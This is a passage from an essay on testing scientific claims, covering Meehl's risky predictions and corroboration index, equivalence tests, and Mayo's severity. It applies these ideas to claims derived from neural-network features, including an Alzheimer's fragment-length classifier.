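The physicists could not yet derive the function $f$, but they could plot $\lambda^5 u$ against $\lambda T$ for several temperatures and see that all the points fell on one curve. A separate curve for each temperature would have refuted the law.

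A point value is a single number that allows only for measurement error. Meehl derived one from his conjecture that a dominant gene predisposes people to schizophrenia. If about half of the patients' parents carry the gene, and a psychological test is positive in a share $p_s$ of carriers and $p_n$ of non-carriers, the test should be positive in $\tfrac{1}{2}p_s + \tfrac{1}{2}p_n$ of the parents. With invented values of 80% for $p_s$ and 10% for $p_n$, the predicted share is 45%. A result of 25% would mean the gene conjecture is wrong or the test is less accurate than Meehl assumed.

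Meehl used Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance, as an example of separate methods agreeing on one number. Scientists have about a dozen independent ways to estimate it, and the results are all reasonably close. A large disagreement would have shown that at least one of the methods, or the theory behind them, was wrong.

Meehl tried to bring this idea into psychology through what he called consistency tests. Suppose a population contains two types of people, in shares $P$ and $1-P$, and two test scores $y$ and $z$ that are unrelated within each type. The scores can then be related in the whole population only because the types have different averages. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, should be

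$$\mathrm{cov}(y,z) = P(1-P)\,\Delta_y\,\Delta_z$$

where $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_z$ are the differences between the two types' average scores. If the types are equally common and differ by 4 points on both tests, the covariance should be 0.25 × 4 × 4 = 4. Meehl's method estimated the quantities on the right without anyone knowing who belonged to which type, and the covariance on the left came directly from the scores. A large mismatch was a warning that the estimates were unreliable.

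Meehl and his colleague Robert Golden applied four such checks to 600 simulated samples. In 228 of them, at least one estimate was wrong by more than the researchers had decided to allow, and the checks flagged all 228. They also wrongly flagged 36 of the other 372. This result is impressive, but the checks could easily perform worse on real data, because the simulated scores followed bell-shaped distributions and Meehl and Golden had used preliminary simulations to help set the checks' limits.

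### One label, six predictions

The label "short DNA fragments in patients" can be turned into a series of increasingly demanding claims. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a fragment is short if it has fewer than 150 letters, and the quantity measured is the percentage of each person's fragments that are short. Given background knowledge, the average percentage in patients could be anywhere from 10 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than in controls. The last column of the table gives the chance that a baseless prediction would succeed if every difference in that range were equally likely and the measurements were perfect.

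| Prediction | What would refute it | Chance of success by luck |
|---|---|---|
| The share of short fragments differs | A difference of exactly zero | 100% |
| It is higher in patients | No difference, or a lower share | 50% |
| It is at least 2 points higher | A difference below 2 points | 40% |
| It is 3 to 5 points higher | A difference below 3 or above 5 points | 10% |
| The excess peaks at 132 letters, give or take 2 | A peak at another length, or no peak | 4% |
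| Two independent estimates of the DNA from one type of dying cell agree within 1 point | A larger disagreement | 10% |

To test the prediction about the peak, a researcher would take each length from 50 to 150 letters and subtract the share of the controls' fragments that have that length from the share of the patients' fragments that do. The choice of 132 letters matters because many explanations that involve dying cells would lead biologists to expect a peak near 147, the length wrapped around a nucleosome. Predicting a peak there would be much less risky than 4% suggests.

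The two estimates in the last row come from a simple model. Suppose 20% of the fragments in ordinary blood are short, compared with 60% of those from one type of dying cell. If these cells supply a share $q$ of the patients' DNA and none of the controls', the difference between the groups is $(60 - 20)q = 40q$ points. A difference of 4 points implies that $q$ is 10%. The fragments' methylation provides another estimate of $q$. If that estimate were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20%, it would be within 1 point of 10% one time in ten. The model also implies a function form, since the percentage of short fragments should rise linearly with $q$ across patients.

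A result within the narrowest range also satisfies the three broader predictions above it. The peak and the agreement concern other quantities, so either prediction could fail even if the difference were exactly 4 points. If the predictions of the 3-to-5 range, the peak and the agreement were independent, a baseless theory would have a probability of 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,500, of getting all three right. Using one sequencing run for both estimates of $q$ would weaken this evidence, because a single processing fault might distort both.

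### Meehl's corroboration index

Suppose one theory predicts a positive correlation, another predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observed value is 0.4. Only the first prediction is correct. According to a summary of *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl nevertheless thought the second theory deserved more attention, because it allowed only a tenth of the range from −1 to 1 and missed by a twentieth of that range.

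Meehl's corroboration index turns this judgement into a number. It multiplies closeness, which is how near the result came to the predicted interval, by intolerance, which is how much of the plausible range the prediction ruled out:

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{\text{deviation}}{S}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{tolerance}}{S}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the width of the plausible range, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*. The tolerance is the width of the predicted interval, and the deviation is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the result falls inside it. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains that the limits of the plausible range can come from the definition of a scale, physical facts or background knowledge.

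In the short-fragment example, $S$ is 20 points. The prediction that patients have a higher share allows 10 of those points, so it scores 0.5 whenever it is right. The prediction that their share is 3 to 5 points higher allows only 2. If the observed difference is 6 points, this second prediction misses by 1 and scores (1 − 1/20) × (1 − 2/20) = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The last column of the table gives each prediction's average score if every difference from −10 to +10 is equally likely.

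| Prediction | Observed: 4 | Observed: 6 | Observed: −6 | Average by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| At least 2 points higher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 3 to 5 points higher | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.68 |

The index has a serious flaw. If patients turn out to have 6 points *fewer* short fragments, the 3-to-5 prediction has the wrong sign and misses by almost half the plausible range. It still scores (1 − 9/20) × 0.9 = 0.495, about the same as a correct directional prediction. A narrow prediction also gets a high average score even with no evidence behind it. Someone who always predicted a difference between −1 and +1, whatever the subject, would average about 0.72 and never score below 0.495.

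This matters because Meehl wanted to judge theories by their average score over many experiments. A long series of baseless narrow guesses would average a higher score than a perfect record of directional predictions. The choice of plausible range can make this problem worse. If the range were −20 to +20, the 3-to-5 prediction would score 0.74 for the same result of −6.

Meehl also rescaled the index so that a weak theory scores 0 and a strong one scores 1. The simplest formula that moves a directional hit from 0.5 to 0 and leaves 1 unchanged is $2C - 1$. With this formula, the near miss at 6 points scores 0.71 and the wrong-sign result scores −0.01. The rescaling makes it obvious that a directional hit is worth little. But any such rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the wrong-sign result still scores about the same as the directional hit.

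A better fix would be to subtract the average score that the same prediction would get by luck. The 3-to-5 prediction would then score 0.22 for a hit, 0.17 for the near miss and −0.19 for the result of −6, while a correct prediction of direction alone would score 0.06. These scores still depend on the assumption that all plausible values are equally likely, but a badly wrong prediction would count against the theory.

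Hogarty's *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences* presents the index as a possible standard measure of how far research supports a theory. Researchers could use it that way only if they agreed on the plausible range for each quantity. The formula also doesn't account for sampling error, so a difference of 6 points counts the same in a study of 25 people as in one of 25,000.

### The smallest difference that counts

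Researchers who cannot justify a narrow range may still be able to state the smallest difference that would matter, which statisticians call the smallest effect size of interest. In the example, it might be 2 points. A difference of 0.3 points would then no longer count as a success, however many people the study included.

Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, responded to Meehl with a similar proposal, the good-enough principle. Under it, researchers should choose a margin before the experiment and count any result within it as close enough to the prediction. Someone who predicts a direction should also specify how large the change must be. Serlin and Lapsley argued that physicists need a margin too, because no theory is exactly true, so a perfectly precise measurement would refute every point prediction.

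The principle removes much of Meehl's paradox when the background differences are small. Suppose a field is full of real but meaningless differences of about half a point. Very large studies would confirm half of all baseless predictions of a direction, but almost no baseless predictions of a difference of more than 2 points. If the background differences were typically 3 points, the studies would confirm half of the baseless predictions of either kind.

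Serlin and Lapsley accepted that randomly chosen directions would succeed half the time in such cases, but replied that scientists always deduce the direction from a theory. This isn't always true of feature labels, because a researcher can read the sign of a correlation from the training data and then attach whatever label seems to explain it. In a passage quoted on his Wikipedia talk page, Meehl accepted the good-enough principle but doubted that Serlin and Lapsley's statistical method was as helpful as they thought.

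Their method reverses the usual significance test. The null hypothesis is that the true value lies *outside* the margin, so researchers have to collect enough evidence to show that the prediction is close. In their worked example, a theory predicts a mean of 10, and the margin is half a standard deviation. A sample of 32 observations has a mean of 9.8 and a variance of 1.2. The test statistic is

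$$F = \frac{32\,(9.8 - 10)^2}{1.2} \approx 1.07$$

which is below the critical value of 1.38, so the prediction passes. If the sample mean had been 9.7, $F$ would have been 2.4 and the prediction would have failed. A mean of 9.7 is only about 0.27 standard deviations from 10, well within the margin, but 32 observations are too few to be confident that the true mean is within it as well.

Tests of this kind are now called equivalence tests. A common version uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the true value is above the lower limit and the other to show that it is below the upper limit. With a 5% threshold for each, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. If the limits are −2 and +2, a researcher can use the test to show that any difference is too small to matter. An ordinary non-significant result cannot show this, because it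 may only mean that the study was small.

The same procedure works for the prediction of 3 to 5 points. Suppose the percentage of short fragments has a standard deviation of 5 points within each group.

| People in each group | Estimates that would confirm 3 to 5 points | Chance of confirmation if the true difference is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 0% |
| 200 | 3.82 to 4.18 | 28% |
| 500 | 3.52 to 4.48 | 87% |
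| 1,000 | 3.37 to 4.63 | Over 99% |

With 100 people in each group, the confidence interval is wider than the predicted range of 3 to 5 points, so no result can confirm the prediction. A result can still refute it if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval crosses either limit, the test is undecided, and researchers should report it that way. The prediction "at least 2 points higher" is much easier to confirm. If the true difference is 4 points, a study with 200 people in each group will confirm it about 99% of the time.

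The right threshold depends on what the claim is for. A hospital might want a blood test with an AUROC of at least 0.8. If both groups have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 5 points, their averages must differ by about 6 points to reach that. A difference of 2 points gives an AUROC of only 0.61. A laboratory studying how cells die might still care about a 2-point difference if no known fault in sample handling could produce a difference of more than 1 point.

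Serlin and Lapsley suggested a margin that reflects the error of the best available technique. This is a sensible minimum, but a difference large enough to measure may not be worth finding. For a feature-based claim, the margin should also exceed the usual background differences. A researcher could set it above 95% of the differences that an earlier cohort shows in unselected properties of the DNA, with all differences expressed in standard deviations.

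Wherever the threshold comes from, the researcher has to set it before seeing the test data. Someone who has already seen a difference of 1.4 points could easily decide that the threshold should have been 1 point all along. The written prediction should also fix the definition of a short fragment, the population, the number of participants and the analysis, since changing any of these can move a result across the threshold.

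### Many directions at once

Some psychologists have defended directional predictions. Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox*, agreed with Meehl that a single correct direction is weak evidence, but blamed the prediction, not the significance test. He defended a solution others had proposed, which is to test several directional predictions from the same theory. He argued that most studies are complex enough to allow this, and that the theory gets reasonable support if all or most of the predictions succeed.

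Several correct predictions of direction can together be strong evidence for a theory. If ten such predictions are independent, a baseless theory has a 1 in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If a true theory gets each one right 90% of the time, ten successes multiply its odds relative to the baseless theory by about 357.

A mixed record is harder to interpret. Meehl mocked reviewers who counted seven significant successes and three failures and concluded that the theory was well supported. Serlin and Lapsley thought this kind of counting could be reasonable, because successful theories in physics had also faced many contrary results. They thought researchers should look for a disturbing factor before giving up a theory.

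Likelihood ratios show that this disagreement depends on how often a true theory should get the direction right. If it should be right 90% of the time, seven successes and three failures multiply the theory's odds by 0.49, so the record is evidence against it. If it should be right only 70% of the time, because the instruments are poor or other influences often interfere, the same record multiplies the odds by 2.3. Seven out of ten is therefore at best weak support, and a researcher who wants to count it as support should say beforehand how often the theory's predictions would fail if it were true.

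The larger problem for claims about features is that the directions are seldom independent. If ten predictions concern the mean, median and percentiles of the same fragment lengths, they may nearly all succeed or fail together. Suppose ten differences follow bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. A baseless claim that all ten are positive will then be right one time in 11, compared with one time in 1,024 if the differences were independent.

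Predictions about features from one network are often not independent, because the features may respond to the same property of the input or tend to be active together. In the Alzheimer's blood-test study, the nine features that mattered most all correlated with fragment length, so correctly predicting the direction of each would be much closer to one success than to nine.

Predicting a mix of increases and decreases can make a claim much harder to get right by chance. With the same correlations of 0.5, a baseless claim that five particular differences are positive and the other five negative will be right only one time in 2,772, because the shared influence that pushes all ten differences the same way makes this mixed pattern less likely. A biologist might predict more short fragments from regions active in one type of brain cell, fewer from regions active in another, and no meaningful change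 in patients with Parkinson's disease. A fault in sample handling that shortened all fragments would not produce this pattern. The prediction of no change needs an equivalence test, since a small study could otherwise appear to confirm it simply by failing to detect a change.

Researchers also have to derive the directions from the claim, not from the data. If a researcher copies ten independent signs from a training set of 10,000 cases, there is about an 82% chance that all ten are right, even if the true correlations are only 0.02. If they are right, a large enough study of similar people will confirm them. This would show that the correlations are stable but would not support the label, because the researcher did not use the label to make the predictions.

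Predicting only the direction of an effect is sometimes enough. Meehl gave the example of a farmer who wants to know whether potash increases corn yield. If the farmer spreads it on randomly chosen plots and those plots yield more, there is hardly any explanation other than the potash. The statistical hypothesis is almost the same as the practical claim, which is rarely true for claims about features.

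### When a field has no numbers

Critics of Meehl's programme object that young fields don't have theories that yield numbers. Broers (2021) makes this point with Meehl's own weather example. Someone with a purely verbal theory of the weather could predict that it will rain in April, or that April will be wetter than May, but not that it will rain on exactly seven days. Broers adds that psychologists have tried to get around this by taking effect sizes from earlier studies, but that these numbers do not come from the theory.

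Meehl shared some of this worry. He thought parts of psychology might never have theories strong enough to produce the tests he wanted, although he disliked the idea. He also rejected the demand that every respectable theory be testable immediately, since some theories in physics and biology could not be tested until better instruments were available.

If researchers in such a field are told to supply numbers anyway, they may invent them. Suppose a laboratory predicts a difference of 3 to 5 points only because a reviewer asked for a range, and then observes 1.5. This refutes the range, but it is little evidence against the label, which never implied that range. The laboratory would learn more by first finding out how to measure short fragments reliably, how much they vary from day to day, and which other illnesses affect them.

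This is a good argument against premature precision, but it doesn't justify treating a directional success as strong support. Researchers who are still exploring can report an estimate with its uncertainty and say that they haven't tested a theory yet. Many of the predictions on Meehl's list also require no numbers from the theory. A verbal theory can predict the order of several groups or a pattern of increases and decreases, and either prediction can be much riskier than a single direction. A trained network may provide numbers where a verbal theory cannot, but those numbers need their own justification.

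Effect sizes from earlier studies are also more useful than the objection suggests. Trying to confirm one tests whether the effect is stable, which researchers need to know before they try to explain it, though Broers is right that confirming it does not support any particular explanation. Suppose a first study with 200 people in each group finds a difference of 4 points, again with a standard deviation of 5. If the effect is the same in a second study of that size, the new estimate should fall between 2.6 and 5.4 points 95% of the time. Researchers can calculate this interval from the first study's results instead of inventing a number. It covers about 14% of the plausible range, so the prediction is nearly as risky as 3 to 5 points.

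This works only if the first study is large enough. With 25 people, split as evenly as possible between patients and controls, the same calculation gives an interval from −1.5 to 9.5 points. That interval covers 55% of the plausible range, so the prediction would be no riskier than predicting the direction.

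## Measuring how severe a test was

A prediction can be risky and still get an easy test. If a researcher predicts a difference of 3 to 5 points, tries twenty datasets and reports only the one that fits, the success is weak evidence. Severity, in Deborah Mayo's sense, depends on how the researcher tested a claim as well as what the claim ruled out.

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, set two conditions for passing a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce a worse fit if the claim were false. In their example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that she has mastered the material if hardly anyone who had not mastered it would have scored so high.

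In her 2018 book, Mayo wrote this as a function, which Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, reproduces:

$$\mathrm{SEV}(T, x, C) = \Pr(\text{worse fit with } C;\ \text{not-}C)$$

Here $T$ is the test, $x$ is the data and $C$ is the claim. The semicolon means that the probability is calculated assuming $C$ is false. A severity of 0.95 means that if the claim were false, this test would have given a worse result 95% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the claim is true.

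### Severity of a claim about an average

Suppose a researcher takes $n$ measurements with a known standard deviation $\sigma$ and gets an average of $\bar{x}$. The claim is that the true mean $\mu$ is above some value $\mu_1$. A worse fit would be a lower average. The claim is false if $\mu$ is $\mu_1$ or anything less, and the hardest of these cases to rule out is $\mu = \mu_1$, so researchers calculate severity there:

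$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = \Pr(\bar{X} \le \bar{x};\ \mu = \mu_1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar{x} - \mu_1}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

$\bar{X}$ stands for the average that a repetition of the study might give, and $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a value. In the main example from Mayo and Spanos, 100 measurements have a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error is 0.2. The null hypothesis is that the mean is at most 12, and an average above about 12.4 is significant at the 2.5% level. If the measured average is 12.6, the claim that the mean is above 12.2 has a severity of $\Phi(2)$, or 0.977. The severity falls to 0.69 for the claim that the mean is above 12.5, and to 0.5 for above 12.6.

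For the opposite claim, that the mean is *at most* $\mu_1$, the severity is one minus this value. This helps interpret null results. An average of 12.3 is not significant, and Mayo and Spanos's optimist, Ms Rosy, might conclude that the mean is no higher than 12.1. The data are poor evidence for that claim, which has a severity of 0.16, but excellent evidence that the mean is no higher than 13, which has a severity of 0.9997.

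### How severity differs from similar measures

For the claim that the mean is above the null value, severity is simply one minus the p-value. The p-value stops there, while severity can also be calculated for larger effects. Suppose three studies with 25, 100 and 400 measurements all get a p-value of 0.025. The claim "above 12.2" has a severity of 0.93 in the smallest study, 0.83 in the middle one and 0.48 in the largest, because a large study can reach significance with a tiny effect. (Mayo and Spanos print almost the same three numbers for "above 12.1". This appears to be a slip, since their formula gives 0.96, 0.93 and 0.83 for that claim.)

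Power doesn't depend on the result, so researchers can calculate it before they have any data. In the example, the power to detect a mean of 12.2 is 0.17, whether the average later turns out to be 11.8 or 12.39. Glymour shows in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that, for a claim of the form "above $\mu_1$", severity is 1 minus the power recalculated with the observed result as the cut-off, and not, as people sometimes say, that power itself. The two are opposite tails of the same curve. High power therefore lowers the severity with which a barely significant result supports a large effect.

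This deals with part of Meehl's paradox. If a study of 100,000 people finds a correlation of 0.02, the claim that the true correlation is above 0 passes with a severity of almost exactly 1, and the claim that it is above 0.1 passes with a severity of almost exactly 0. A researcher who reports both severities can't present a trivial correlation as an important one. But the paradox also concerns the step from a correlation to a theory, where severity helps less. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, denies that statistical significance is enough for a substantive theory to pass a severe test.

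A confidence interval doesn't distinguish between the values inside it. If the average in the example is 12.4, the one-sided interval covers everything above 12. Someone could read this as support for a mean above 12.5, although that claim has a severity of only 0.31.

Popper's measure compares how probable the result is with and without the hypothesis, so it uses only the result that occurred. Severity also depends on what the researcher would have done with other results. Mayo quotes the statistician Barnard, who pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis that things had to turn out exactly as they did. This hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, so it gets the highest possible score on Popper's formula. But the severity of the test is zero, because someone could have made up a hypothesis that fit any other result equally well. Popper knew about this problem. According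 to Mayo, he regarded his formulas as only potential measures of corroboration and did not think the seriousness of an attempt at refutation could be fully formalized.

Glymour criticizes severity for not improving with more data. If the true mean is exactly $\mu_1$, the severity of the claim that the mean is above $\mu_1$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however large the study is. A researcher who accepts every claim with a severity above 0.95 will then be wrong 5% of the time, even with a million measurements. Glymour shows that to avoid this, the threshold must rise with the sample size. But the problem arises only when the true mean is exactly $\mu_1$. As the study grows, the severity falls towards 0 if the true mean is even slightly below $\mu_1$ and rises towards 1 if it is slightly above.

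### The severity of the Alzheimer's result

The same formula gives a rough severity for the classifier that Goodfire built from fragment lengths and tested on 25 people. Its AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. An interval of this kind is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.39/3.92, or about 0.10. The severities below are estimates from this interval, and Goodfire did not report them. The last column assumes that a study of 275 people, 11 times as many, gets 0.78 again. Its standard error would be about 0.03, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

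| Claim about the true AUROC | Severity with 25 people | Severity with 275 people |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 0.997 | over 0.999 |
| Above 0.6 | 0.96 | over 0.999 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.996 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The data are therefore good evidence that the classifier does better than guessing in people like these, but weak evidence that it does much better. At a severity of 0.95, they support only the claim that the AUROC is above about 0.62. If a hospital needs an AUROC of at least 0.8, the study gives it no reason to think the classifier is good enough. Even with 275 people, the claim that the AUROC is above 0.75 would have a severity of only 0.84, and raising that to 0.95 would take about 750 people.

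The calculation assumes that the errors are normally distributed and equally large at every true AUROC, which is not quite right for such a small study. The standard error in the first row can be calculated more accurately, because the spread of a guessing classifier's AUROC depends only on the number of patients and controls. With 12 patients and 13 controls, the standard error would be 0.118 and the severity 0.991. With 5 patients and 20 controls, the severity would be about 0.97. The conclusion is the same in each case, but the third decimal place in the table means little.

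Severity also makes the Parkinson's check more informative. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62, which implies a standard error of about 0.054. The claim that the true value is below 0.6 has a severity of 0.95, and the claim that it is below 0.55 has a severity of 0.77. So the classifier very probably does not detect Parkinson's well in that dataset, although we can't tell why from the AUROC.

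### Better than guessing and better than methylation

Goodfire also compared fragment length with methylation, which scored 0.55 on the same people, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. The standard error for methylation is about 0.128, larger than for fragment length. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{0.0995^2 + 0.128^2} \approx 0.162$$

The observed difference of 0.23 is 1.42 times its standard error, so the claim "fragment length does better than methylation" would have a severity of 0.92. This claim is harder to test than a comparison with guessing because the gap is smaller and methylation's AUROC has to be estimated from the same few people, whereas guessing's is exactly 0.5. The claim "better by at least 0.1" would have a severity of 0.79.

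However, the errors are probably not independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people. If a few patients have unusually mild disease, both classifiers may do worse, and part of the error cancels out in the difference between their scores. The severity would be 0.98 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.88 if the correlation were −0.5. It would match the 0.997 for "better than guessing" only if the correlation were about 0.77, which seems unlikely because the classifiers use different variables and one of them performs close to guessing.

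To calculate the severity properly, a researcher needs both classifiers' scores for each person. They can then draw many new samples of 25 from these people, with replacement, and record the difference in AUROC each time. The spread of these differences reflects the correlation. The two published intervals do not contain this information, so 0.92 is provisional.

### What lowers severity when claims come from features

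All these calculations assume that the researchers fixed the claim and the classifier before seeing the test data. Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effects" for choices of data, hypotheses or criteria that violate the severity requirement, seriously change the severity, or make it impossible to assess. Claims derived from features are especially prone to these effects because a dictionary contains so many candidate features.

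Suppose Goodfire had tried several unrelated classifiers on the 25 people and reported the best one. If none of them was better than guessing, each would have a 0.26% chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.78, by the rough calculation above. With $k$ independent attempts, the probability that all of them would score below 0.78 is $0.9974^k$. That is 0.95 for 20 attempts, 0.77 for 100 and 0.002 for 2,478, the number of variables Goodfire started from. An AUROC of 0.78 could therefore be strong evidence or none, depending on the number of attempts. The variables overlap, so the real loss of severity would be smaller, but a researcher who did not record the number of attempts could not calculate the severity.

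Goodfire avoided most of this problem by testing in a separate cohort, but the team could still choose which result to emphasize after the test. It tried three kinds of marker, each on its own, and if methylation had scored 0.78, the team could have presented methylation as the discovery. Allowing for three chances lowers the severity of "the best marker is better than guessing" only from 0.997 to 0.992. The danger would be greater if the team changed its measures after seeing the OPTIMA results and then tested the new classifier on the same people.

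Researchers can also choose when to stop collecting data. If they test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of participants and stop at the first significant result, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect that does not exist. Someone who sees only the final dataset can't tell that they stopped this way.

A different problem arises when a rival explanation predicts the same result. Perhaps Alzheimer's does not change how DNA breaks, and the patients' samples differed only because they waited longer in the laboratory. The classifier might then have scored 0.78 anyway, so the test was unlikely to give a worse result. The severity of the claim about the disease is therefore close to zero against this rival, although the severity of "above 0.5" is still 0.997. Testing in a second cohort helps because a fault in how the Oxford samples were handled might not recur in OPTIMA,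 but it does not help against a fault common to both.

Mayo criticizes likelihood ratios because they don't show such gaps. She takes an example from van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who want to define severity in Bayesian terms. Seeing one white swan gives an infinite likelihood ratio in favour of "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but does almost nothing to rule out that 30% of swans are white. Similarly, a result can strongly favour "fragment length reflects the disease" over "fragment length is random" without testing whether fragment length instead reflects sample handling.

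Comparing a classifier with a weak baseline has a similar effect. Enkhbayar selected features linked to the sentiment of film reviews, and also reported that a classifier got 77.4% of the reviews right. Enkhbayar considered this good evidence because guessing would get 50%, but the classifier was scored on the same 4,096 reviews used to fit it. According to the main text, it had 1,024 variables: the 512 features and an artificial copy of each. An ordinary linear classifier fitted to 1,024 variables of pure noise would get about 72% of its training reviews right. The penalty Enkhbayar applied would lower this figure, but the proper baseline is probably well above 50%. The classifier should have been tested on new reviews, where one fitted to noise would get only about half right.

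### Controls that raise severity

A control gives the claim a better chance to fail. For claims about what a network has learned, the simplest control is to repeat the analysis on a copy with random weights, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the phage probes in their 2026 benchmark. The trained Nucleotide Transformer v2 scored 0.951 and the untrained copy scored 0.583, so even the untrained copy would have passed if they had compared the scores only with zero. The claim that training taught the network something useful about phages is severely tested only if the trained network has to score higher than the untrained one.

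An untrained copy of Pleiades would be a useful control for the features that track fragment length. A fragment's length is the number of letters in the input, so it may be easy to recover even from an untrained network. If an autoencoder on the untrained copy produced similar features, they would be little evidence that Pleiades had learned anything. Fragment length could still be a marker of Alzheimer's, because that depends on the patients' blood and not on the network. The control therefore makes tests of response and use claims more severe, but a test of a world claim needs a control from outside the network.

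In a second kind of control, researchers plant a known answer and check whether their method recovers it. The answer can be that there is nothing to find, as with Enkhbayar's artificial copies, which have no link of their own to the reviews. Each feature's score is the weight that a regression gives it minus the weight it gives the copy. A useless feature should lose to its copy about as often as it wins, so researchers can estimate how many useless features win by a wide margin by counting how many features lose by the same margin. In Enkhbayar's 2025 experiment, 129 features won by at least 0.158. The method accepts this cut-off at an estimated error rate of 10% only if at most 11 features lost by that much. This comparison is much more convincing than the 77.4% accuracy, because the regression could overfit to the copies as easily as to the features.

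The planted answer can also be a real signal. Researchers could take data from healthy people, randomly label half of them as patients, and remove some of the longer fragments in certain regions from the "patients'" data. A good method should find fragment length in those regions. Researchers could separately plant a methylation difference that is, in principle, equally easy to detect. This would show whether methylation's AUROC of 0.55 reflects a weak signal or a selection procedure that tends to miss methylation.

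Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, developed a control for rival explanations that draws directly on Mayo's work. It tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict. Coston first recalibrates the predictions for each outcome so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison. The algorithm passes only if its average error is significantly higher for the unwanted outcome than for every acceptable measure of the intended one. If the algorithm predicts the unwanted outcome at least as well as it predicts one of those measures, it has only a small chance of passing. A failure is inconclusive, because the study may be too small.

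Coston applied the test to an admissions algorithm, which passed when the unwanted outcome was gender but not when it was race. A researcher could do the same with the fragment length classifier, using the sequencing batch, the storage time (split into short and long) or an age above 75 as the unwanted outcome. If the classifier predicted the batch as well as the diagnosis, that would be a strong reason to suspect an artefact. But with 25 people, even a valid classifier might not pass.

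### The Bayesian objection

Severity takes no account of how plausible the claim was before the test. The philosopher Colin Howson thought this made Mayo's account unsound, and Dethier (2025), in *Who’s Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?*, reviews the long debate that followed. Howson's example is a medical test that gives the wrong answer for 5% of people with a disease and 5% of people without it. One person in 1,000 has the disease. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they have it is

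$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.019$$

The claim "this person has the disease" is about 98% likely to be false. It still seems to pass a severe test, because it fits the positive result and a healthy person would have tested negative 95% of the time. Confusing these two probabilities is the base-rate fallacy. According to Spanos (2010), critics such as Howson and Peter Achinstein believe that this fallacy totally undermines severity.

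Mayo replies that error statisticians would use Bayes' theorem here, like everyone else, rather than a hypothesis test, because the person comes from a population in which the frequency of the disease is known. Severity is for claims such as "the mean is above 12.2", for which no such frequency exists. Dethier finds that this reply is correct, and that statisticians from Ronald Fisher to modern textbook writers draw the same distinction.

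Mayo has also made a more questionable reply to a version of the example about a student, Isaac. He comes from a town where one student in 1,000 is ready for college. In *Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014), she denies that Isaac therefore has a 0.001 probability of being ready. Her denial is hard to reconcile with her willingness to use a known frequency for a randomly selected patient. If nothing else is known about Isaac, the frequency in his town seems just as relevant.

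Achinstein argues that people want to know whether they have good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that they can't learn this from its passing a severe test unless they also have a prior probability. This objection doesn't depend on the medical example. Dethier replies that the critics have not shown that error probabilities matter less than posterior probabilities, but he doubts that Mayo's positive arguments would persuade anyone who did not already favour her approach.

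The objection matters in practice for features. Suppose 33 of the 32,768 features in a dictionary reflect a real but unknown biological difference, and a laboratory tests each one with the same 5% error rates. About 31 real features and 1,637 useless ones will pass, so fewer than 2% of the successes will be real. The laboratory can also detect this problem by applying severity properly. If it tests the whole dictionary and announces whatever passes, it would almost certainly have something to announce even if every feature were useless. Its claim to have found a real difference therefore has a severity close to zero.

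The two approaches differ more when a laboratory tests one claim fixed in advance. A Bayesian would require much stronger evidence for a strange claim than for a plausible one, which seems right. If a classifier based on birth dates had scored 0.78 on the same 25 people, few researchers would believe that it was better than guessing, although its severity would also be 0.997. An error statistician can reply that birth dates have failed many earlier tests. Mayo and Spanos allow background knowledge into the assessment, including errors that other studies have ruled out, but their formula does not include it.

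On the other hand, a Bayesian needs a prior probability, and nobody has a good one for an unfamiliar feature. If 10% of feature-based claims were true instead of 0.1%, about 68% of the successes in the calculation above would be real instead of 2%. Machete complains that such calculations require the share of tested hypotheses that are true, which nobody knows well, and that they treat power as a single number, although it depends on the size of the effect.

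Bayesians and error statisticians also disagree about selection. For many Bayesians, the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, so it doesn't matter whether a researcher chose the hypothesis beforehand or stopped collecting data at a convenient moment. Mayo considers this the main reason not to replace significance tests with likelihood ratios. Her criticism applies to a researcher who compares only the selected claim with chance. It applies less to one who spreads the prior probability over every claim the label could have meant, because a fit that was bound to occur then provides no support. But that researcher needs the same record of attempts that an error statistician needs to calculate severity.

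## Deriving a number from a network

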